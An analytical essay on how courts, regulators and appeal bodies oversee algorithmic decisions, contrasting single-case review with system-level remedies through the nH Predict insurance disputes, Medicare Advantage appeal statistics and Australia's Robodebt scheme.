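# Case-by-case review and system-level remedies in the external oversight of AI deployments

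## Single outputs, whole systems and the bodies that oversee them

Companies and public agencies use artificial intelligence to make or prepare decisions about people, such as how long an insurer pays for nursing care, whose benefit claim looks fraudulent, and which posts stay online. Courts, regulators, appeal boards and other outside bodies oversee these uses. They can rule on one decision at a time or require a change to the system that produces the decisions. A body can rule well on individual decisions without requiring any change to the system, as happened in a dispute over American health insurance.

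Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on August 3, with orders from her doctor to keep off the leg for at least six weeks. Her insurer was UnitedHealthcare, through a Medicare Advantage plan, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. An algorithm estimated that she would need 15 days. Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news outlet STAT that the insurer stopped paying a couple of days after the 15 days ended, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. Millam lost two appeals, stayed for nearly three months and was billed almost $40,000. In November 2020 a judge found that the insurer had given no good reason for the refusal and should pay in full.

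The ruling applied only to her bill. NaviHealth, a sister company of the insurer, runs an algorithm called nH Predict that estimates how long patients will need care. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep patients' combined nursing-home days within 3% of the algorithm's projection, and it cut the margin to less than 1% for 2023. Former case managers said they could lose their jobs for missing the target. The company denies that it uses the tool to refuse care or rewards staff for doing so, and says that medical directors make the decisions based on Medicare's criteria.

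A patient who wins an appeal against a coverage denial may soon face another denial. In the summer of 2022, Gary Bent was recovering from brain surgery in a Connecticut nursing facility. His widow, Gloria Bent (2023), told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Gloria S. Bent* that she had defeated two attempts to end his coverage, on July 24 and August 3, by appealing to an outside reviewer called Kepro. A third denial came within days, and Kepro upheld it, though she had seen no remarkable change in his condition. Christine Huberty (2023), a lawyer who represents such patients in Wisconsin, said in *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* that the plan usually issues a new denial a few days after the reviewer overturns one.

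### Outputs, deployments and systems

An *output* is whatever an AI system produces for use. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. In Millam's case, the output was the figure of 15 days. The refusal to pay was a further step, and a physician formally makes that decision at NaviHealth. Huberty told Ross and Herman that she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint, so a patient may contest the refusal without seeing the output behind it.

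A *deployment* is the use of an AI system on people in a particular setting, together with the staff, thresholds and rules around it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, even if another organisation built it. Recital 13 of the AI Act similarly defines a deployer as any person or body using a system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and several regional insurers all relied on NaviHealth, so one fault in its nH Predict tool could affect many deployers at once.

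An *external overseer* is a court, regulator, tribunal, ombudsman or review board outside the organisation running the AI. In *case-by-case review*, it decides whether one output or decision was wrong and what the affected person should get. A *systemic failure* is a fault in a system's design, data, rules or incentives that produces wrong outputs repeatedly, or unevenly across groups. A *system-level remedy* is a required change to the system itself, such as its model, thresholds, defaults or procedures, and it affects all later outputs.

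"System" here includes both the model and the way an institution uses it. Several former NaviHealth employees thought the algorithm was useful and blamed the way managers applied it. If they were right, a more accurate model would have done little to fix the failure, and the remedy would have been to drop the target. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI, likewise lists a system's design, its outputs and the surrounding institution's practices as separate things people contest.

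### Three kinds of failure

An *isolated error* has a cause confined to one file, such as a clerk entering the wrong diagnosis or a physician missing the page that records daily antibiotic infusions. Someone can correct it by reading the file properly and reversing the decision, and nothing else needs to change. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) identifies three kinds of evidence that justify a reversal: incorrect data about the person, neglected evidence that should have overruled the prediction, and "predictive multiplicity", where comparably good models disagree about the same person. A reviewer can often find the first two in the file but needs access to the models to show that they disagree.

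A repeated error with one cause can look like an isolated slip to someone reviewing a single file. In 2021 NaviHealth employees complained that one physician kept overruling their recommendations for longer care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A physician who habitually leaves files unread will keep issuing wrong refusals. A much larger case involved MiDAS, the state of Michigan's software for handling unemployment claims. Psyche's essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that MiDAS tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and that roughly 85% of those tags, or about 34,000, were false.

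Some patterns are *visible only across many outputs*, and unequal error rates are the standard example. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician whom Ross and Herman interviewed, warned that the neediest patients would suffer from a projection based on averages. Suppose an algorithm projects 17 days of care for each of 100 patients, but 50 of them need 12 days and the other 50 need 22. The projection is exactly right on average, but if the insurer stops paying on day 17, each of the 50 sicker patients loses five days of necessary care. A reviewer handling one of those patients' cases can award the five days. But to discover that the losses all fall on the sicker half, or mostly on people who live alone, someone has to compare many files and know who is in them. NaviHealth has not disclosed how the patients in its database break down by age, race, gender or income.

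A wrong output does not by itself prove that the system is at fault. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that platforms moderate too many posts to avoid all errors. For Douek, the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. A body that only decides whether one post should have stayed up can avoid both questions.

### Who may act, and who may order a change

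An overseer's two most important powers are to act before anyone complains and to order a change to the system. The table shows the usual position, though statutes vary by country.

| External overseer | May it act without a complaint? | May it order a change to the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Court | No. Someone has to sue. | Yes, if the claim and the law support such an order. |
| Tribunal or other appeal body | No. The affected person has to appeal. | Usually not. It upholds, reverses or replaces the decision. |
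| Data protection authority (EU) | Yes. | Yes, where the system processes personal data. It can also ban the processing. |
| Market regulator (EU AI Act) | Yes, if it has sufficient reason to see a risk. | Yes. It can require correction, withdrawal or recall. |
| Ombudsman | Some may; many need a complaint. | Usually not. It recommends. |
| Private review board | Usually not. It takes appeals and referrals. | Usually not. It recommends, and the company decides. |

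Courts have the widest remedies but the least control over which cases reach them. A judge may award one plaintiff money, which is case-by-case review, or order the defendant to change its procedures, which is a system-level remedy, so the same court can provide both forms of oversight. In Arkansas, legal aid groups and beneficiaries sued the state over a scoring tool that had sharply cut home-care hours under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* reports that a 2023 settlement brought damages and systemic reforms, including detailed explanations for any future reduction. An administrative law judge, who hears a Medicare patient's appeal after the early rounds, decides only whether the plan owes that patient the care in dispute.

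EU privacy law provides for both case-by-case review and system-level remedies. According to a review in the legal-scholarship journal Jotwell, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that an algorithm makes without human involvement, and where it allows them, it generally gives the person affected a right to human intervention. The regulation also lets data protection authorities investigate on their own initiative and order a company to change how it handles personal data.

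Market regulators under the AI Act are the furthest removed from individual complaints, since neither Article 79 nor Article 82 requires an identified person who has received a wrong decision. *Article 79*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, obliges an authority to evaluate a system once the authority has "sufficient reason" to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 79*, the authority requires corrective action if the system breaks the rules, and can restrict or prohibit the system if the operator does too little. Under Article 82, also on the European Commission's site, the authority must require changes even to a high-risk system that complies with the whole Act if it finds that the system presents a risk.

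American health insurance also has a regulator of this general type, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. Since January 2024 its rules have required private plans to judge medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, and its Medicare director promised audits, with fines or a freeze on enrolment as possible penalties, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. Such a rule binds every plan, whether or not a patient appeals. Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, still describes insurers using AI to deny care, and says patients can now use AI to contest denials. Medicare itself has begun testing AI to preapprove several services, and doctors and patients complain of red tape, as Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.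 CMS acts as a deployer in that programme, so the external overseer has to be another body.

Private review boards have the least power over the system. The best known is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to hear disputes over posts. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy advice does not. Ari Waldman, a law professor reviewing Douek's work in Jotwell, called it theatre, with "little to no impact on how the whole system works".

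### From a wrong output to the end of an order

A system-level remedy usually requires several steps in sequence. A system produces a wrong output, and someone reviews it. Someone, perhaps at a different body, detects that the output is part of a pattern. An overseer with the power to order a change does so, someone monitors whether the deployer complies, and the overseer eventually releases the deployer from supervision.

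The sequence can stop at any stage. Millam's case ended at review. A class action over nH Predict, filed in November 2023 by the family of another Wisconsin patient, Gene Lokken, has gone further. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that by September 2026 the suit had survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information. This information is evidence about a system, but no court has yet ordered UnitedHealth to change that system.

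Most of the terms for the later stages come from American court cases over schools and prisons. A *structural injunction* is a court order that requires an institution to reorganise how it works and keeps the court involved until it has. A *consent decree* is a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. A *monitor*, called an auditor in some decrees, is an outside person or firm that checks compliance and reports on it. A *special master* is an officer a judge appoints to find facts, supervise compliance or recommend further orders. A *receiver* is a person a court appoints to run all or part of an institution in place of its managers.

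### What each form of oversight is for

An individual hearing gives a person redress, which for Millam was the price of three months' care. A hearing can also delay the harm while the case is under review. When Gloria Bent appealed, her husband's coverage continued until Kepro had decided. An order issued two years later to redesign the system would not have helped him.

Case-by-case review also makes the deployer answer for its reasons and lets the affected person be heard as an individual. Millam's daughter said of the insurer's staff, "It's simply a process thing to them." The Bent family asked why people who saw patients only on paper could override those who were treating them. A lower error rate would not resolve either complaint. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2024), list correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity and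 assigning responsibility as separate reasons for putting a human in the loop. A hearing can serve all four purposes, though a cursory one may serve none, and hearings do little for the dignity of a patient who must win again every few days.

Psyche's essay questions whether individual appeals even reduce error. It cites research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which adding human review to simple statistical tools tends to produce more mistakes, and it predicts that better-off families will appeal more often. The research seems to me too narrowly focused on prediction to settle a case like Millam's, where the judge could look at what had actually happened since the estimate. The essay's own Michigan figures also count against its argument. People working with MiDAS made false fraud findings about 44% of the time, which is a terrible rate but roughly half that of the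 software. The essay argues more convincingly that people are entitled to "a well-calibrated instrument" as well as a correct decision in their own case, and it proposes mandatory audits or an ombudsman to enforce this.

System-level oversight serves that second claim. It addresses how many errors a system makes and whom they affect, including people who never complain, but it does not compensate those wronged by an earlier version. Kaminski argues in *Binary Governance* that no single approach can address all the concerns about dignity, the legitimacy of a system's reasoning, and error and bias, and therefore proposes combining individual rights with systemic regulation. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly treats a person's right to contest a decision as a complement to structural intervention.

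People who accept that both are necessary can still disagree about how much reviewing individual cases improves the system. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that post-by-post correction cannot govern mass decision-making and yields "accountability theatre". In a reply presented by the Berkman Klein Center, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Kate Klonick objected that calling some things systemic and others not is no substitute for analysing the system. Participants in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on public-sector AI, thought individual challenges had less potential to change a system than collective ones such as class actions. These informed opinions don't settle whether individual rulings do change systems. An overseer that rules on single cases has corrected a systemic failure if outputs improve for people whose cases it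 never heard. For Millam's judge, such a person would be the next patient with a 15-day estimate and a leg that cannot bear weight.

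## Which wrong decisions reach a reviewer

Millam's judge could help the next patient with a 15-day estimate only if that patient also brought a case. She would have to learn of the decision, suspect that it was wrong, have the means to appeal and then actually appeal. After all that, she would need a reviewer who recognised the error. Wrong decisions drop out at every stage, so the share that review corrects is a product:

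c = n × s × m × a × r

Here *c* is the share of all wrong decisions that review corrects, and *n* is the share that the affected people learn about. Of the people who learn of a wrong decision, a share *s* suspect an error. Of those, a share *m* have the means to appeal, and of those, a share *a* file an appeal. The reviewer recognises the error and reverses the decision in a share *r* of these appeals. Each factor after *n* is a share of the cases left after the previous stage, so the multiplication holds even if the stages influence one another.

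In a hypothetical case, if 90% of people learn of the wrong decision, half of them suspect an error, half of those can afford to appeal, 60% of those do, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, then c = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 11%. Almost nine in ten errors go uncorrected, although none of the five figures looks alarming on its own. A perfect reviewer would raise c only to 13.5%.

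### Where people drop out

Millam learned that her insurer had stopped paying when she received the bill. It is harder for a patient to know that a refusal is wrong. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2022) reviewed refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers and found that some insurers had applied clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's coverage rules. A patient has to know those rules to see the problem. Other insurers had asked for more documents when the records on file were sufficient, which a patient could easily mistake for an ordinary paperwork delay.

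Appealing also takes time, which a patient waiting in a hospital bed may not have. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, an initial refusal of prior authorization (the insurer's approval before treatment begins) delayed post-hospital care by five to six days on average, and many members pay a daily charge while they wait.

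KFF's comparison of three kinds of care suggests that people appeal more when more is at stake. Patients and their doctors appealed 36% of refusals for long-term care hospitals, where Medicare pays an average of $43,000 per stay. They appealed 31% for inpatient rehabilitation ($24,000) and 18% for skilled nursing facilities ($16,000), the kind of place where Millam stayed. Wrong refusals of less expensive care therefore probably go uncorrected more often, though three data points don't prove that price drives appeals, since the patients differ too.

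Sometimes the institution doesn't allow appeals at all. When the pandemic stopped the International Baccalaureate's exams in 2020, the organisation estimated grades for 175,000 students from coursework and past data. According to Psyche, students could not appeal the predictive part, so *a* was zero for errors in that part and the quality of the reviewers made no difference.

### Why appeal statistics do not give the error rate

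In Medicare Advantage, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses at least in part, was 80.7%. These figures don't show what share of all refusals were wrong, because the overturn rate covers only appealed refusals, and the roughly 9% of refusals that ended in a reversal leaves out any wrong ones that nobody appealed.

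Consider 1,000 refusals. Patients appeal 115 of them, and reviewers reverse 93 and uphold 22. Assume for now that reviewers reverse every wrong refusal they see and no correct one. Then 93 refusals were wrong and 22 were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 885, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9.3% (93 in 1,000), if all of those were right, to 97.8% (93 + 885 = 978 in 1,000), if all of them were wrong.

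In general, if *p* is the share of refusals appealed and *o* is the overturn rate, the share of wrong refusals lies between *p* × *o* and 1 − *p* × (1 − *o*). The gap between these bounds is 1 − *p*, the share that nobody appealed, so better reviewers cannot narrow it. The share of errors that appeals corrected could be anywhere from 100% at the lower bound to 9.5% at the upper.

The same calculation works for care after a hospital stay, using June 2024 figures from 19 insurers. The skilled nursing row comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The next two rows take their overturn rates from HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* and their shares of refusals and appeals from KFF.

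| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals overturned | Possible share of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower overturn rate of 67%, but only for non-urgent requests at six large insurers. The new disclosure rules do not require insurers to publish how many refusals their members appeal. Nobody can calculate the bounds without that number, so 2024 remains the latest year for which both figures are public.

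Sampling refusals at random, appealed or not, avoids the problem. The inspector general did this with 2019 refusals from 15 large insurers and found that 13% of the refused coverage requests met Medicare's rules, according to the American Hospital Association. Members appealed 7.5% of refusals that year and won more than 80% of those appeals, so appeals reversed at least 6% of all refusals. If every reversal corrected a real error, appeals fixed nearly half of the errors, far above the 7.5% appeal rate. The true share is probably lower, because some reversals come after a doctor supplies a missing document, and the original refusal may have been correct without it.

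### The insurer reviews first

A more basic reason to doubt the assumption of perfect reviewers is that the reviewer in these figures is the insurer. A Medicare Advantage appeal goes first to the company that refused the request. If the company upholds its refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent review entity. KFF points out that losing there hurts the plan's star rating, a public measure of its quality. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to reverse its refusals on appeal, regardless of the merits.

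An insurer can keep its weakest refusals from external reviewers by reversing them one at a time when members appeal, which greatly limits what those reviewers see. In 2024, members appealed 11.5% of refusals and insurers upheld 19.3% of those, so about 2% of all refusals went on to external review, and those were the ones the insurers had chosen to defend. The selection was more extreme at UnitedHealth, which reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals for skilled nursing facilities, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. That left three in every thousand of these appeals for the external reviewer.

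HHS OIG collected data from the insurers, so it did not need to wait for those cases. NaviHealth handled half of the requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided in-house and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and that the refusals nobody appealed were a cause for concern. These figures cover requests for admission, whereas Millam and Bent disputed how long their care should continue. The figures also do not show what part nH Predict played.

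### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the class action over nH Predict, the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model had a 90% error rate and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the 90% figure. But Potter explains that the plaintiffs base this figure on the share of challenged refusals that were reversed, which makes it an overturn rate.

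If both of the plaintiffs' numbers are right, then of 10,000 refusals patients appealed 20 (0.2%) and won 18 (90%). The share of wrong refusals could then be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%, so nH Predict could be wrong 90% of the time, but these two numbers cannot establish it. It is also doubtful that the 0.2% applies to these patients. Healthcare Dive traces it to a KFF analysis of 2021, but Medicare Advantage members were already appealing 7.5% of refused authorization requests in 2019, so the figure probably describes another kind of claim or another insurance market.

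Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group agrees that Lokken's side appealed and that the later care was not covered, but denies wrongdoing.

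The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has so far ruled on which claims may proceed and what evidence the plaintiffs may see. Medicare claimants must normally complete the official appeals before they sue. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) waived that requirement because further appeals would be futile. It also held that federal Medicare law displaced most of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept to its written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

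The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs internal records on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, how the company evaluated and paid its care coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code. According to a Senate report cited in the order, the company's refusal rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase doesn't show that the extra refusals were wrong, and the court did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

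As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials of care. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification and sets a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Everyone in the Lokken case knows that the insurer refused something, but a patient whose insurer wrongly approves a claim has no reason to complain, even though someone else pays. In October 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reported that six employers were suing UnitedHealth over alleged improper approvals and undisclosed fees in health plans that the employers fund themselves. Whether or not software made those approvals, the party that pays has to notice such errors, usually long afterwards and from accounts covering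 thousands of claims. A system that wrongly favours people at the public's expense may have no such party checking it.

Other errors never reach the affected person as a decision. Suppose an employer's software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20. An applicant whom the software wrongly ranks 150th learns only that she did not get the job. She doesn't know her rank and may not know that a ranking existed, so *n* is close to zero. The same is true when a city's prediction tool overlooks a household's defective water pipe, because nobody tells the residents that their street won't be dug up.

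People who contest their own decisions can still miss disparities between groups, as with the averaged projections described earlier. HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. A resident who appeals could not show this gap from her own file. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as residents already receiving some of the care, and the inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators look into the reasons.

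### How appeals can add errors

In an essay in Psyche, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, predicts more appeals from better-off families and argues that these appeals can increase the total number of errors. Wealthy parents might, for example, contest low grades that their children deserved. If the human reviewers also make mistakes, some of these parents will win, and each win will replace a correct grade with a wrong one.

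Suppose an algorithm grades 1,000 students and gets 100 grades wrong. Sixty families appeal, 20 with a wrong grade and 40 with a correct one. The reviewers fix 16 of the 20 wrong grades but also raise 20 of the 40 correct ones. The number of wrong grades rises from 100 to 104 (100 − 16 + 20). The overturn rate is 36 out of 60, or 60%, which a reader of the annual report might take as a sign that the appeals process is working well.

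Review increases total error when reviewers overturn correct decisions more often than they fix wrong ones. How often this happens depends mostly on whether reviewers can check the facts. A reviewer judging what grade a student would have earned in a cancelled exam has little evidence to check, so a persistent student may get a higher grade than they would have earned. A reviewer with payroll records in an unemployment case is harder to mislead. Huq's essay suggests that review could increase total error but does not measure whether it does.

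His point about who bears the errors holds even if reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose an algorithm makes 50 errors against rich families and 50 against poor ones, and reviewers correct 40% of the errors against the rich and 10% of those against the poor. That leaves 30 errors among the rich and 45 among the poor. The reviewers ruled correctly in every case, but a system that had treated the two groups equally now treats them unequally. Students also don't appeal grades that an algorithm set too high, so if it favoured wealthier schools from the start, as critics alleged of Britain's A-level predictions in 2020, appeals leave that advantage in place.

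*A Right to a Human Decision*, a 2020 law review article by Huq, proposes a systemic right of appeal, under which a person complains that the algorithm itself performs badly. The review would examine whether the algorithm's design produces a high error rate, whether vulnerable groups bear a disproportionate share of the errors, and whether the designer can justify its choices given the best technology available. Huq calls this a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that courts can enforce. He prefers audits to individual lawsuits because those who complain give a partial and possibly distorted picture. An auditor could also find errors that nobody complains about, which even a systemic right of appeal could miss if someone still had to invoke it.

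### Whether reviewers recognise the error

The last factor, *r*, depends on people noticing that a machine is wrong. Legislators have relied heavily on people to do this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green concluded that most research on how people work with algorithms suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He warned that such rules give false reassurance and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a faulty tool onto the employee who signs off on its output.

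That evidence is at least five years old, and it concerns a slightly different task. Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment the algorithm produces its result, such as a judge reading a risk score before deciding on bail. A reviewer on appeal comes later, knows that someone disputes the result, and often has new evidence. This should make errors easier to spot, as it did for Millam's judge, though less so when the reviewer sees only the file that led to the algorithm's error.

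Recent data from health insurance suggest that reviewers are inconsistent. HHS OIG found that on appeals over inpatient rehabilitation in June 2024, one insurer reversed 14% of its refusals and another reversed 86%. The gap may partly reflect differences in the quality of the insurers' initial decisions or in the cases patients chose to appeal, but a patient's chances still seem to depend a good deal on which company's staff read the appeal. Reversal rates also don't measure how well reviewers recognise errors, because a reviewer who reverses nearly everything will catch nearly every error without recognising any of them. Measuring this properly would require giving reviewers files in which the right answer is already known.

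### What might let more errors through to correction

Better notice should raise *n* and *s*. Since January 1, 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons when they refuse a request, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. If a patient who cannot stand reads that her insurer refused care because she can walk 50 metres, she knows what to contest. It is not yet known whether the rule leads to more appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers already report their appeal numbers to the government, so their data should eventually show whether it does. Data from Medicaid and the individual insurance marketplaces may not, because insurers there need to publish only percentages and can leave out how many appeals they received, according to the KFF analysis of the new disclosures.

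Free representation would affect *m* and *a*. Huq expects wealth to determine who appeals unless an advocacy group steps in, and lawyers like Huberty already do this work for some patients. That is a plausible reason to fund more of them, but neither Huq nor the inspector general measures how much representation changes who appeals or who wins. If representation mainly helped people with strong cases, it would also reduce the risk that appeals add errors.

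Somewhat more evidence exists on automatic referral, which sends a case to an independent reviewer without the patient having to request it. Medicare Advantage has this step, but Medicaid managed care and the marketplaces do not. In 2025 the overturn rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. The comparison is rough, because the three markets cover different people and services, and UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid without any automatic referral.

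Automatic referral currently helps only people who have already appealed once. Sending every refusal to an outside reviewer would remove the first four stages and leave only the reviewer's skill. In the invented example, this would raise the share of errors corrected from 11% to 80%. For Medicare Advantage, it would have meant 4.1 million reviews in 2024, and reviewers would still have seen none of the 48.7 million requests that insurers approved in full.

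## What a ruling on one case changes in the system behind it

If an outside reviewer had read all 4.1 million refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2024, the reviewer would still have ruled on them one at a time. Whether later patients got better initial decisions would have depended on how the insurers used those rulings.

A ruling on one case can affect other cases in four ways. It may set a *binding precedent*, which later decision-makers have to follow. The reviewer may add a *recommendation* to change the system, though the deployer can reject it. *Repeated losses* may become so expensive that the deployer would rather fix the fault. And *publicity* may lead people with the same complaint, journalists and politicians to put pressure on the deployer.

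The fewer wrong decisions reviewers correct, the more each correction has to cost the deployer before errors stop saving it money. Suppose a wrong decision saves the deployer an amount *g* if nobody corrects it. Reviewers correct a share *c* of wrong decisions, and each correction costs the deployer that saving plus an extra amount *L* in fees, penalties or staff time. On average, a wrong decision then gains the deployer (1 − c) × g − c × L, which is positive unless L is at least g × (1 − c) / c. With c at 11%, as in the earlier invented example, L has to be about eight times what the error saves. An appeal body that orders only the payment the person was already owed keeps L close to zero, so wrong decisions save the deployer money at almost any correction rate below 100%. This can happen without anyone at the deployer intending it, because corrections never cost enough to make them look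 for the cause of the errors.

### Robodebt: one mistake, several hundred thousand debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran it from 2015, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the underlying law and policy. The software used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning.

People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office usually had only an annual figure. DHS's software divided that figure by 26 and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference, often with payslips from years earlier, or they were given a debt.

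Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The software averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and counts that amount as undeclared income in each fortnight she reported zero. If the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates a debt of A$425 for each fortnight, or A$5,525 in all. The method works for someone with the same income all year, but many people claim benefits because their income has just changed.

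By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review all the evidence and replace the department's decision with its own. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. Other members also set debts aside.

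Each of these rulings bound the department only in the case decided. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier welfare decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not read them. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, but neither department appealed. The Royal Commission that later investigated found that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reported. It also found that DSS had been shielded from bad publicity because the cases stayed out of public view.

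Recipients who won could not appeal, because they no longer had a debt. Only the agency, as the losing side, could take the question to a body whose answer would be public. It was better off not doing so, because it could drop one debt and go on collecting the rest.

Part of the failure was neglect. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, identifying the legal principles in them or bringing important ones to senior officials. Officials also did not always want clear legal answers. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and DSS left it in draft.

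### What ended Robodebt

Victoria Legal Aid took the question to the Federal Court in February 2019 on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The government recalculated her debt to zero before the court could rule. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund of about A$1,700 the government had taken toward a debt of about A$2,750. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that it could not defend debts based only on averages. On November 19 the government announced that it would stop raising such debts. Eight days later the court declared, with the government's agreement, that Amato's debt was invalid.

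The law had not changed in the roughly 32 months since Carney's ruling, and Amato's argument was essentially the same as Carney's. But the government now had to defend averaging in public, before a court whose judgment would have applied to everyone's debts.

A class action also began in November 2019. In the settlement a year later, the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. It also withdrew more than A$1 billion in uncollected debts. In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, an interview study of Australian public-interest litigation, Fraser and Stardust (2025) credit the threat of liability with stopping the scheme after tribunal rulings, press reports, an Ombudsman's report and a Senate committee had failed to. The dates suggest a slightly different account, in which Amato's case forced the government to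 stop and the class action did more to get the money back.

Neither case produced a precedent in the full sense. The government conceded Amato's case and the class action settled, so no judge had to decide the contested points after a full argument. Fraser and Stardust note that the settlement orders made no binding law. The system changed because of exposure, combined with a potential bill for every debt at once.

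The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, and its findings led the claimants to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland wrote in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that the overall settlement would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The Federal Court approved it on June 23, 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, so some people will wait more than eleven years after Carney's ruling for their full compensation.

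The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would help a ruling in one case affect others. It recommended that departments identify tribunal decisions with wide legal consequences and show them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish important first-tier decisions. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decision-making without waiting for anyone to appeal.

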